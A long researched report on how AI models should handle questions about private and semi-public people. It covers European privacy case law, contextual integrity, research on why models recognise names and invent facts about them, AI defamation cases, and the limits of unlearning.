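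The European Court of Human Rights set out criteria for weighing privacy against press freedom in two judgments in February 2012. In Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2), it accepted a German ruling that let the press publish a photograph of Princess Caroline of Monaco on a skiing holiday, because the photograph illustrated a report about her father's illness. In Axel Springer v. Germany, it sided with a tabloid that had reported a television actor's arrest for possessing cocaine. The court considers whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is and how they have dealt with the press before. It also considers how the publisher obtained the information, whether it is accurate, what effect publication has and how severe the publisher's penalty is.

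Search engines raised a different problem, because a lawful old article can come up every time someone searches for a name. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that Google's results for his name included a 1998 newspaper announcement implying that he was in financial trouble. In Google Spain (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask a search engine to remove such results even if the original publication was lawful. This removal, called *delisting*, leaves the page online, and people can still find it with other search terms. The person's rights normally prevail unless there is a particular reason for public access, such as their role in public life. Google's reviewers therefore had to decide who had such a role.

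The right to be forgotten is now in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, according to *Right to be forgotten* (2025), a case-law guide by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may keep a link to sensitive data, such as health information, only if the link is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information. In 2022, it ruled that people can also have results delisted if they show that the information is manifestly inaccurate.

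In 1994 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir named a doctor who had caused a fatal crash while under the influence of alcohol. He received a suspended sentence in 2000 and official rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the paper put its archive online, and the article became the first Google result for his name. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with the letter X in the online article itself. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the publisher's complaint by 12 votes to 5 in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), as Tomlinson (2023) reports in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*.

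The judges started from the principle that archives should stay complete and authentic. They then applied seven criteria, which fit old material better than the 2012 list does:

1. the nature of the archived information;
2. the time since the events and since publication;
3. whether the information is still of interest today;
4. whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since;
5. the harm that continued availability does;
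6. how easily people can reach the information in the archive;
7. the effect of the measure on freedom of expression and of the press.

The doctor was not well known, and the article had no topical, historical or scientific interest. Anyone could read it for free, which gave him what the court called a "virtual criminal record". The original print version was not changed.

Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* criticises the decision as an unnecessary extension of the right to be forgotten that harms press freedom and archives. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, thinks the balance was fair. The publisher had argued that delisting would have done less damage, which is a good argument against altering an archive. But the doctor had offered to accept a tag that hid the article from searches for his name on the newspaper's site, and the publisher refused. The objection to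 altering an archive also applies much less to a model that leaves out a name, because the article is unchanged.

The clearest contrast with Gates is a 2022 Austrian case, which the European guide also describes. A newspaper published a photograph of a man whose brother worked for a presidential candidate, and called him a convicted neo-Nazi. The conviction was about twenty years old and no longer on his criminal record. Austrian courts banned the paper from publishing his picture with that description, and the Strasbourg court accepted the ban. The information was accurate, but the article was not really about him and did not mention that he had served his sentence and behaved well since.

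European courts still decide these disputes case by case. Relevant factors include the public interest of the information, the person's social role and the time that has passed, according to *European Courts and the right to be forgotten*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of a June 2026 version of the guide.

### The shopper, ten years later

Suppose that ten years after the clip, a user asks a model, without giving a reason, who the shopper is, where she works and what her medical history is. A newspaper named her at the time and reported that her employer had dismissed her. A former acquaintance once posted that she had been treated for bipolar disorder. She never went to court over any of this, so a publisher has no court record to rely on.

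Her name would probably pass the American link test, because the subject of public interest is how millions of people came to condemn her, a stranger, over a trivial quarrel. She could cite Briscoe and say that her identity adds nothing to the story after ten years. But the California Courts of Appeal (1988) rejected a similar argument from a woman who said that a story might be newsworthy but her name was not. The judges thought that requiring newspapers to leave out names would "overhaul journalism as we know it". Her name has also been in print before, so a court might not regard it as private at all.

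Under the European criteria, the model should withhold her name. She holds no office, committed no crime and never sought attention, and the quarrel has no historical importance. Her name would also let the user look up everything else about her. Anonymisation would protect her here, but delisting would not, because it removes results from searches for a name, and this user has the clip but not her name.

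Whether to name her former employer is harder to decide. The dismissal is part of the story, and people can reasonably debate whether companies should sack staff over a viral clip, so the company's name is linked to a matter of public interest. Under the European test, the company's conduct may deserve scrutiny, but naming it makes her easy to identify. A model could say that her employer dismissed her without naming the company. The name of her present employer fails both tests, because that company had no part in the events and naming it would mainly tell a stranger where to find her.

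The link test is hardest to apply to her bipolar disorder. An editor could argue that the disorder explains the outburst, much as Shulman's despair helped to explain the nurse's work. The exception for disproportionate intrusion should still rule it out, since the quarrel was trivial and the diagnosis is intimate and may have had nothing to do with the outburst. European law leads to the same result more simply, because health data has special protection and nobody needs the diagnosis to understand the clip. The rest of her medical history has no link to anything in the story.

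The tests give different results for her name and possibly her former employer, but the same results for the other facts. The European result is the better default for a model when the only public interest is in an old event. A model can explain the clip, the reaction and the dismissal without identifying her.

### Whether coverage creates its own justification

A common objection is that newsworthiness is circular. Newspapers cover the shopper, readers become curious about her, and editors then cite that curiosity as proof that she is newsworthy. The judges in Shulman recognised that if "newsworthy" just means that people are interested, it covers everything that sells, but if it means that people ought to be interested, judges become editors and guardians of taste.

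The link test does not depend on the size of the audience. The Supreme Court of California said in Shulman that material is not of legitimate interest merely because it attracts viewers. A court has to identify a subject that matters for some other reason, such as emergency care, and then decide whether the fact helps people understand it. Forty million views of a quarrel in a queue do not make a psychiatric diagnosis relevant to the quarrel.

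That reply works only if the subject is something other than the person. If an editor may define the subject as "the woman in the queue video", every fact about her is linked to it, and the reasoning is circular again. The Sidis case shows how easily this happens, because the New Yorker's subject was Sidis himself. A model can guard against this by describing the subject without referring to the individual and checking whether the fact would still matter if only forty people had seen the clip. The company's decision to dismiss someone over a private quarrel might still matter, but the woman's diagnosis would not.

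The test still requires value judgements about which subjects matter. Courts are right to be wary of making them, for the sake of press freedom. A developer has less reason to defer to whatever attracts attention, because its model can withhold a fact without preventing anyone from publishing it. But a widely used model can make information harder to find, so the objection to these judgements is strongest when a refusal would keep people from learning how someone used power, and weak when the missing fact is a private person's diagnosis.

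## Contextual integrity: whether information fits its setting

The law on private facts would not help the engineer if a model told a recruiter about his bad knee and his parent's illness, but many people would still feel that neither was any of the recruiter's business. *Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy, explains this reaction. Under this theory, people respect privacy when they pass information on according to the norms of the setting it came from, so sharing a fact can violate privacy even if anyone could have looked it up.

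Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) because older accounts of privacy dealt badly with the monitoring of people in public. She built on political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", which divides social life into areas with their own rules. In *Privacy in Context* (2009), she argues that people who complain about privacy mostly object to improper sharing, since they know social life depends on sharing.

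### Five parameters and two stages

The theory deals with *information flows*, meaning transfers of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum's 2004 article had two kinds of norm, as Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains. Norms of appropriateness determine which facts suit a setting, and norms of distribution determine how they may travel. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates the later version, which describes each flow by five parameters:

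- the *subject*, whom the information is about;
- the *sender*;
- the *recipient*;
- the *information type*, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a race time;
- the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, for money or because a law requires it.

Contextual integrity describes the subject, sender and recipient by their roles, such as doctor, customer or friend, because norms depend on roles. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence is following an ordinary norm. If the doctor then sells that description to an advertiser, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have all changed.

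Norms belong to a *context*, Nissenbaum's word for a part of social life such as health care, education or friendship. Each context has typical roles, activities and, most importantly, purposes. A website is not a context in this sense. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) defended that point after the White House proposed in 2012 that companies should respect the context in which people provide their data. Technology companies implied in their comments that the context might be the platform, or even the company's business model. If so, a company could change its privacy obligations by changing its product.

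Judging a flow takes two stages. The first compares it with the setting's existing norms. If a new practice departs from those norms by changing the people involved, the type of information or the transmission principle, it is a *prima facie* violation, meaning it is wrong unless someone can justify it.

In the second stage, an analyst looks for a justification by considering who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and free speech, and finally whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. Nissenbaum's main example is medicine. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, so leaking records damages health care as well as embarrassing patients. A doctor who reports an infectious disease to public health officials also departs from strict confidentiality, sometimes against the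 patient's wishes, but that flow serves the purposes of health care. Extracts from the book hosted by Internet2, an American university technology consortium, divide the two stages into nine steps, from describing the new practice to recommending for or against it.

### Why sorting facts into public and private fails

Many privacy rules sort information into public and private and protect only the private part. People who follow such rules tend to worry about intimate information even where everyone expects it to be shared, as between patient and doctor. They also leave ordinary information unprotected, although people can care a lot about who has it. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) mentions the annoyance people felt when the electronics chain Radio Shack asked for a name and address for a cash purchase.

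She also quotes the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman's example of a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but does not discuss her sexuality with her family and coworkers in Sacramento. Neither "public" nor "private" describes her sexuality in both settings. A model that classified it as public because she had marched down a city street would have no reason to keep it from her coworkers.

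Comparing the five parameters also reveals changes that are easy to miss when a setting or record is simply labeled public. People in a street can usually see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera, so the camera removes reciprocity even though the street is as public as before. A court file contains the same words on paper and online, but far more people can read the online copy, and for different reasons.

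Sorting information into categories is quicker, and Nissenbaum accepts it within a carefully defined setting. For instance, a hospital might reasonably put mental health records in a stricter category than its other records. A general-purpose model has no fixed setting, because anyone might ask it about the engineer for any reason.

### Nine requests about the engineer

Suppose a model can find three things about the engineer. The first is the biography he wrote for a conference, which lists his employer, his software and his past talks. The second is a forum post in which he apologised for a slow reply and explained that a parent was seriously ill. The third is his charity race result, which the organiser published with his finishing time and age group. A colleague, a recruiter considering him for a job and a stranger who gives no reason each ask about all three.

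| | Recruiter | Stranger | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference biography | Give it | Give it | Give it |
| Forum post about the illness | Withhold it | Withhold it | Depends on which colleague |
| Charity race result | Withhold it | Depends on the question | Give it |

He wrote the biography to tell people who had never met him what he works on. All three users belong to that audience, so it does not matter which of them is asking.

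The forum post had a narrower audience, the programmers who were waiting for his answer. If a model gives it to the recruiter, health information about a relative moves from a technical forum into hiring. Employers can expect to learn about a candidate's education and past jobs but not, to use Nissenbaum's example, their marital status, so the flow is a prima facie violation. A claim that employers need to know whether a new hire will be distracted wouldn't justify it, because the purpose of hiring is to find someone who can do the job, and a recruiter who quietly drops carers from the shortlist defeats that purpose. The forum would suffer too, because programmers would stop explaining their absences if an explanation could keep them from getting work. The post is also about the parent, who never published anything, so the engineer's own openness isn't enough to justify sharing it.

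"Colleague" is too vague a role. He was addressing people who maintain the software with him, including one who wants to know why bug reports have gone unanswered, but a colleague from his office may be someone he decided not to tell.

Race organisers publish results for runners and their supporters. A colleague who promised to donate if the engineer finished needs to know whether he did. The recruiter would learn his age group, which is irrelevant to his ability to write software, and might read too much into a slow time. The stranger's case is harder and depends on the request. People browse race results, so a model can share them, including the engineer's, with a stranger who asks how the race went. A stranger who starts from the engineer's name and wants to know everything about him would be adding the result to a profile rather than following the race.

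Changing the transmission principle can reverse an answer. If the engineer wants part-time work and asks the model to help him tell the recruiter about his parent, the model should help. There may also be a case for a sixth parameter, the use that a recipient makes of the information. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add it, and in 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. This parameter would help with the biography, since the details that interest a genuine recruiter would also help someone write a convincing fraudulent job offer.

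### The "already public" argument

People usually object to withholding any of this information because it is already public. Nissenbaum called this a "knock-down" argument in 1998, because philosophers, judges and companies had treated it as decisive. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM containing the names, addresses, household incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. They cancelled it after some 30,000 letters of protest. Their executives still maintained that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, because the information came from the public domain and was not intimate.

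Applied to the forum post, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can already read the post.
2. If anyone can read something, there are no remaining conditions on who may receive it or why.
3. Passing on information that has no conditions attached harms nobody.
4. Therefore, a model that repeats the post harms nobody.

Nissenbaum accepts that anyone can read the post but rejects premise 2, which she thinks depends on an ambiguity about what the person agreed to. Shoppers accept that other shoppers will see what is in their trolleys, but they have not agreed to let a company record the contents, combine them with other records and sell the result. Similarly, someone who buys a pregnancy test in a chemist's has to let the people nearby see it, but has not consented to having the purchase announced.

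She distinguishes letting people observe something from giving up control over it, and points out that patents and copyright already let inventors and authors disclose their work while keeping control of it. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because copyright protects an author's wording but leaves readers free to repeat the facts. The supermarket example is better, because premise 2 is least plausible for the shopper, who released nothing herself.

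Premise 3 is doubtful too. Nissenbaum recalls the murder of an American actress whose killer had traced her through drivers' records. Public anger over the murder led Congress to restrict the sale of such records.

The best defence of the argument appeals to other people's freedom. Someone who walks through town in a red sweater cannot expect passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or never mention it. Giving the wearer control over that information would restrict what everyone else may notice and say. The engineer spent fifteen years posting on forums that he knew anyone could read. A user can find the post with a search engine, so a refusal protects the engineer very little, and it lets a technology company decide who deserves to read public text. Wealthier users could hire an investigator anyway, so the refusal would mainly affect everyone else.

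This defence is convincing for a single fact that the user already has or has nearly found. If a user pastes in the forum post and asks about the illness it mentions, the model protects nobody by pretending not to have read it. The defence is much weaker when the model finds the information itself. A red sweater is harmless information partly because one passer-by sees it once and soon forgets. Nissenbaum contrasts this with an example from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, in which neighbours write down everything they see from their windows and then combine their notes. Nobody has looked anywhere improper, but together they have a detailed profile of everyone who uses the street. AI agents can now do this kind of work cheaply. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of under $3 per profile. The free speech argument is also weaker against a model withholding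 information than against a legal ban.

### Problems in applying the theory to a model

Several of the answers in the table depend on who is asking, and a model usually cannot verify that. Anyone can claim to work with the engineer. Nissenbaum holds that a description with a missing parameter is ambiguous, so a model that applied her view strictly could not reach a verdict.

The developer could address this by evaluating a practice instead of a single answer, as the nine steps in her book do. The practice here would be giving a certain fact to everyone who claims to be a colleague, including liars. Someone who lies to get the race result can do little damage with it, so the model can take the user's word. Someone who lies to learn about the illness could do more, so the model should say only that he had warned of slow replies, which is all that someone waiting for a bug fix needs.

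The sender's role is unclear as well. A model answering questions about the engineer might resemble a librarian, a well-informed acquaintance or a private detective, who all follow different norms. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis raised the same difficulty about search engines in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). Nissenbaum has compared search engines to libraries, which makes the user a researcher whose reading deserves protection. Diamantis says Google would probably describe its users as consumers of its services or as a product for its advertisers, and the theory gives a neutral judge no way to choose among these descriptions. Nissenbaum rebuts Google's description by arguing that a business model is not a context, but her argument doesn't settle whether a model should follow a librarian's norms or a detective's, so the developer has to choose and defend the choice.

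Norms online are often unsettled. In the shopper's case, even the setting is hard to identify, because the quarrel took place in a shop, the clip spread as entertainment and journalists may treat it as news. If norms were just whatever most people approve of, they might permit identifying strangers, since the TikTok commenters whom Gilbert and colleagues studied were mostly happy to see it done.

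In Nissenbaum's 2019 article, the analyst handles a practice with no clear precedent by mapping the flow and then going straight to interests, values and purposes. That works for the shopper, since naming her would do her serious harm and help nobody understand the quarrel. But the judgment then depends entirely on the second stage.

Diamantis thinks the second stage is too vague for that. A judge must weigh freedom, efficiency, democracy, security and other values without ranking them, so almost any result can be reasonably defended. He cites another critic, James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts given the same facts would reach the same conclusions. Diamantis has legal use of the theory in mind, and there the objection is serious because the better-funded side can exploit the vagueness. But he offers no replacement and concedes that every rival theory may be worse. The objection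 matters less for a developer, which can decide once how much weight to give each value and publish the result, although the published rule would then settle many cases that the theory leaves open.

Another worry is that the theory favours existing custom. Nissenbaum admits that the first stage, taken alone, is "inherently conservative". She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually reflect a compromise between many interests, but concedes that critics may call this naive, since powerful people have more say over what becomes customary. Suppose pottery students traditionally keep quiet about how their teachers treat them. A former student who writes that the potter humiliated beginners has broken that norm, and a model that stopped at the first stage would omit the account. The second stage corrects this mistake, because future students need to know and his teaching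 is part of his public role.

Custom can also change for the worse. Diamantis predicts that company practices that survive a court challenge will gradually become normal, after which the theory provides few grounds for objecting to them. Similarly, if AI models spend several years compiling profiles of anyone a user names, people will come to expect it, and the first stage will no longer identify a violation. Nissenbaum wrote in 1998 that some norms must protect something of independent value, or people would simply get used to surveillance. A developer should therefore start from how programmers treat one another on the forum, not from what users have come to expect of models.

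### How AI researchers have used the theory

Researchers have built benchmarks and privacy tools for language models based on contextual integrity. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine of these works and argues that none applies the theory properly. Seven describe flows with all five parameters. But only one, by Cheng and colleagues, treats privacy as appropriate flow. The rest measure things such as leaks of sensitive data, sharing more than a task needs or breaches of regulations. None of the nine judges flows against real norms or carries out the second stage.

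Most of the works use laws or people's stated preferences in place of norms. Fan and colleagues and Li and colleagues test whether models comply with statutes such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that photographing someone on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use preferences instead, asking eight annotators to rate how appropriate each flow was. But people may dislike a flow that serves an important purpose, such as the reporting of infectious diseases, or like one that serves none. Both substitutes could mislead a model about the people in this report. American law would generally let a publisher repeat the engineer's post, and people who enjoyed the clip might well say in a survey that the shopper should be named.

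Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also question the experiments. Rewording the question or reordering the possible answers can change a model's judgment of whether an information flow is appropriate, and the works they reviewed did not control for this.

Some of these researchers had already conceded part of the criticism. Cheng and colleagues noted that their annotations may not reflect norms, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues called defining privacy norms an open problem. Both groups, along with Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of their studies. The researchers could also argue that a benchmark needs an answer key and that nobody has an authoritative list of society's norms to base it on. Nissenbaum herself allows researchers to use fewer parameters when the setting fixes the others. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the existing work is still useful,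 and that researchers may use the framework to study legal compliance or preferences if they state that purpose.

More accurate labels would be enough for a research paper, but not for a model that answers millions of people. A model trained to agree with annotators will pick up their view of what is normal, including their prejudices, without learning when a norm should be set aside. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want academics, officials and companies to deliberate about norms together, which would take a long time. Meanwhile, a developer could ask annotators to record which purpose of the setting each flow of information serves or damages. A reviewer who disagreed about the recruiter and the forum post could then dispute the annotator's reason, which is difficult when the only record is a rating of "inappropriate".

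## Questions answered from the model's memory

The nine requests about the engineer assumed the model had three accurate facts in front of it. A model that answers without searching the web has only its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and it can produce a false biography as fluently as a true one. A rule about which facts to withhold doesn't protect people from claims the model makes up.

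### From name to answer

A model reads a name as a few tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its early layers combine these at the last token of the name. The model then forms an internal signal of whether the name is familiar, and later layers carry facts associated with the name to the point where the answer begins.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler components. They compared basketball players, films, cities and songs for which the models got at least two facts right with ones for which they got everything wrong. One component was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name component in the smaller model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown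 names, and even one about a famous player. Amplifying the known-name component made it invent facts about a player who did not exist. The signal therefore helps determine whether a model answers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model. The model declines to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, turns this default off, but an invented one, such as Michael Batkin, does not. When the researchers forced the "known answer" signal on, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

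The same error can happen without any interference. A familiar name can override the model's default of declining to answer, even if the model has learned nothing else about the person, and the model then makes up something plausible. In one example, it credited a famous AI researcher with a well-known paper that other people had written, but declined to name any paper by a less famous researcher. The decision to answer seems to depend partly on whether the name is familiar, which doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the fact the user wants.

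Some models hardly ever decline to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four small Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. The models' internal activity distinguished famous names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, yet in 2,520 answers about athletes they refused twice and hedged once. The largest model was consistently right about only 19 of 42 famous athletes under a strict standard, and 33 under a more lenient one. The smaller models typically identified the athlete correctly, then added achievements the athlete never had.

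Whether a model makes up an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, so declining was always the right response. The models made up answers more often when a simple general pattern linked that kind of subject to the answer. Guessing a person's nationality from the sound of their surname is probably an example.

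### Whose names a model recognises

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, products and other entities. A model got credit only for a specific, correct fact it could not have inferred from the question, so invented people scored almost zero. On average, 12% of the models recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 40% recognised a working researcher and 87% recognised an open-source software project. Li and Shi conclude that recognition comes from named work that people write about, and that credentials alone contribute little.

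Software usually scored higher than the person who made it. A model may therefore describe the engineer's code well but have little reliable information about him.

Li and Shi also tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. The highest daily readership of an event's Wikipedia article explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and how long interest lasted added less than five percentage points. They argue that a peak of attention produces many documents containing the name, and that a burst of views without such documents has little effect on recognition. The murder trial produced a burst of articles that named the victim's sister. The potter has far more followers than she does, but hardly any text connects his full name to his bowls.

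A model is therefore more likely to recognise the sister, who has no public role, than the county food-safety inspector, who has one but barely appears online. Other factors that affect recognition are just as unrelated to public roles. Among computer scientists with similar citation counts, models recognised those at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at two other Californian campuses. In Li's earlier work, common East Asian surnames roughly halved recognition.

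A developer can't solve this by asking the model how well known someone is. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) examined two models whose training data is open to inspection. Their judgments of popularity matched how often a name appeared in that data more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. A developer that treated the model's familiarity with a name as a sign of a public role would give the sister less protection than the inspector.

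A model can also attribute a celebrity's details to a private person with the same name. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the names of 995 famous people to ordinary people in short invented texts, and asked three current models to label only what each text supported. When a text stated a different occupation from the celebrity's, no model replaced it with the celebrity's. When a text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did when the person had a made-up name. A one-sentence warning that the person might only share a famous name removed these errors but made gender labelling somewhat worse.

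### Are people in the middle worse off?

The misfires suggest that models might give their worst answers about semi-public people. The sister's name may be familiar enough to switch off a model's default refusal, but too little has been written about her for the model to have learned accurate details about her life. A model would be more likely to decline to answer if her name had never appeared in its training data.

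Models answer more accurately about better-known subjects. In *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge, GPT-4 scored about 65% on the least popular people and above 90% on the most popular. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, by the popularity of their subjects. From the least popular group to the most popular, correct answers rose from 5% to 52%, and inventions unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject fell from 94% to 34%. But errors built on real associations, which are harder to tell from the truth, rose from 1% to 14%.

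There is little evidence about people who are neither famous nor unknown. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between known and unknown, and Brzezinka compared only famous, obscure and invented people. *Beyond Questions* (2026) included a middle group, with 200 entities of all kinds at each of three levels of popularity. About 76% of GPT-5.4's statements were correct for the least popular group, 75% for the middle and 79% for the most popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 51%, 51% and 63%. Both models were therefore about equally accurate on the middle and least popular groups. However, GPT-5.4 recalled more about the middle group, and a model that makes more statements at the same error rate will produce more false details in total. Even the least popular entities had entries in Wikidata, a public database, and most private people do not.

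In Li and Shi's test on news events, by contrast, about 27% of answers about the least-read tenth of events neither showed real knowledge nor admitted ignorance. That share fell to 4% for the most-read tenth, with no peak in between. Some of those answers were vague rather than false, and the results may not apply to people.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that people with a moderate online presence are harmed most, and the answer probably depends on the model. A model that always answers will invent the most about unknown people. If a model reliably declines to answer about unfamiliar names, the main risk is with half-familiar ones. The developer could require a stronger signal of familiarity before the model answers, but *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that this makes models abstain more on little-known subjects, in which case the engineer would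 no longer be credited for his code.

Researchers know more about what form the errors take. A model that can't recall who directed a film may name a better-known director, according to *Popular but Wrong* (2025). But in questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. It attributes errors to learned links between a person and an attribute, such as an award or an institution, which can override the details of the question. The sister's name is most strongly linked to a murder, so the most worrying error is that a model recalls the murder but gives her the wrong role in it.

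### False accusations and the law

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three with no connection to any crime, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly, and came close on the difference in their ages. Those details would make the accusation more convincing to anyone who knew him. He told the BBC in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that some people think "there is no smoke without fire". noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, described him as a "regular person" in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. No decision on the complaint appears to be public yet.

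His case also shows that being little known does not protect a person. The model may have produced the kind of story in which a private Norwegian's name usually appears, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

In the United States, people have mostly sued for defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and soon established that the claim was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. The court also considered Walters a public figure because of his radio audience, or at least a limited-purpose public figure because the false claim concerned a gun-rights group. He therefore had to prove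 actual malice, which he failed to do.

Walters's status made less difference than it might seem, because the court found no evidence even of negligence. The shopper, as a private figure, could have lost on the same evidence. Her case would be stronger than his if the reader believed the claim and she lost her job over it, since Walters had no actual losses to recover. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction.

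Two later cases against Google have survived its attempts to end them early. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025. In July 2026, Google failed to get his second suit, this one against Google, dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice, which relies on allegedly incriminating statements about Google from its chatbot. Those statements would be weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce false statements about its maker as easily as about Starbuck.

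James Keene is closer to a semi-public person, because he is known mainly for one story. The television series "Black Bird" dramatised his work as an FBI operative who befriended a suspected killer in prison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving life for murdering three women. This looks like the error the sister should fear, in which the model gives one person in a crime story another's role. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and on October 14 Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that false statements continued long after he had told Google about them. His allegations are unproven, but notice should matter. Even if a company can plausibly say it didn't foresee one false statement among billions of answers,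 it can't plausibly say it was unaware of an error someone had reported.

In a case brought by two publishers, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content, even though they draw on web pages as well as the model's memory (Moody, 2026). The court rejected the argument that Google only passes on what others publish, and temporarily barred it from repeating claims that linked the publishers to scams. The system had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

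### What correction can mean

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, companies must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and train the model further until its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine.

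OpenAI tells users that output may be inaccurate, which noyb treats as an admission that the company cannot comply. OpenAI could reply that, under the regulation, how accurate data must be depends on the purpose for which a company uses it, and that the purpose of a text generator is not to keep records. That reply is convincing when a user wants a short story, but not when someone asks who a real person is and the model presents its answer as fact.

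Regulators have also disagreed about what a company would have to correct. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data, so people's rights apply only to the model's inputs and outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that whether the weights contain personal data depends on the model.

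The quickest remedy is to suppress the output. A developer can filter out a specific false claim, but a differently worded version may get past the filter. Blocking a name outright also affects everyone else who has that name. The developer can also have the model search the web before it answers, and noyb accepts that this may have made the false story about Holmen less likely to recur. None of these measures changes the model's weights, so the error could return whenever the filter fails or search is unavailable.

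*Unlearning* is an attempt to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. In a 2024 benchmark called TOFU, Maini and colleagues trained models on 200 invented authors and then tried to remove some of them. None of the methods they tested made a model behave as if it had never seen those authors.

Information that seems to have been removed from a model can also come back. Deeb and Roger (2024) removed facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other removed facts. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, but 83% after being compressed to save memory, which people routinely do to run models on their own computers. These weaknesses matter most for models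 that anyone can download, since users of a hosted chatbot can't retrain or compress it.

Unlearning is even less suited to Holmen's complaint. Presumably no document ever said that he killed his sons, so there is no false record to remove. The developer could remove the true details about him, but the model might then invent different ones. It would be better to train the model to decline when his name comes up, which restores the default that the misfire switched off. Even that may not last, because *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found that researchers with access to a model's internals could suppress its tendency to decline as easily as strengthen it. A developer should therefore keep a record of reported errors and retest each new model it releases with the same questions.

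### A question about the sister

Suppose a user gives a model that cannot search the full names of a woman and her brother, and asks whether she gave evidence at her brother's murder trial and what she is doing these days. The model has a fairly clear memory of the trial, a fainter one of her statement, and an employer's name that seems to go with hers.

The model should answer the first part, because the trial was public and the user already knows how she is connected to it. The model can say it recalls her reading a short statement outside the court but doesn't recall her giving evidence. If it clearly remembers the verdict, it can give that too, because the verdict helps explain the case.

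The model should leave out her employer, even if it were certain where she worked, because her job has no link to the trial. It also can't tell whether the employer is hers, a namesake's or made up. The same applies to her town, her marriage and how she has coped. The model should say that it doesn't give out details of a private person's current life. Claiming to have found nothing would be a lie, and saying that it had found something but couldn't share it would give the user a reason to keep looking.

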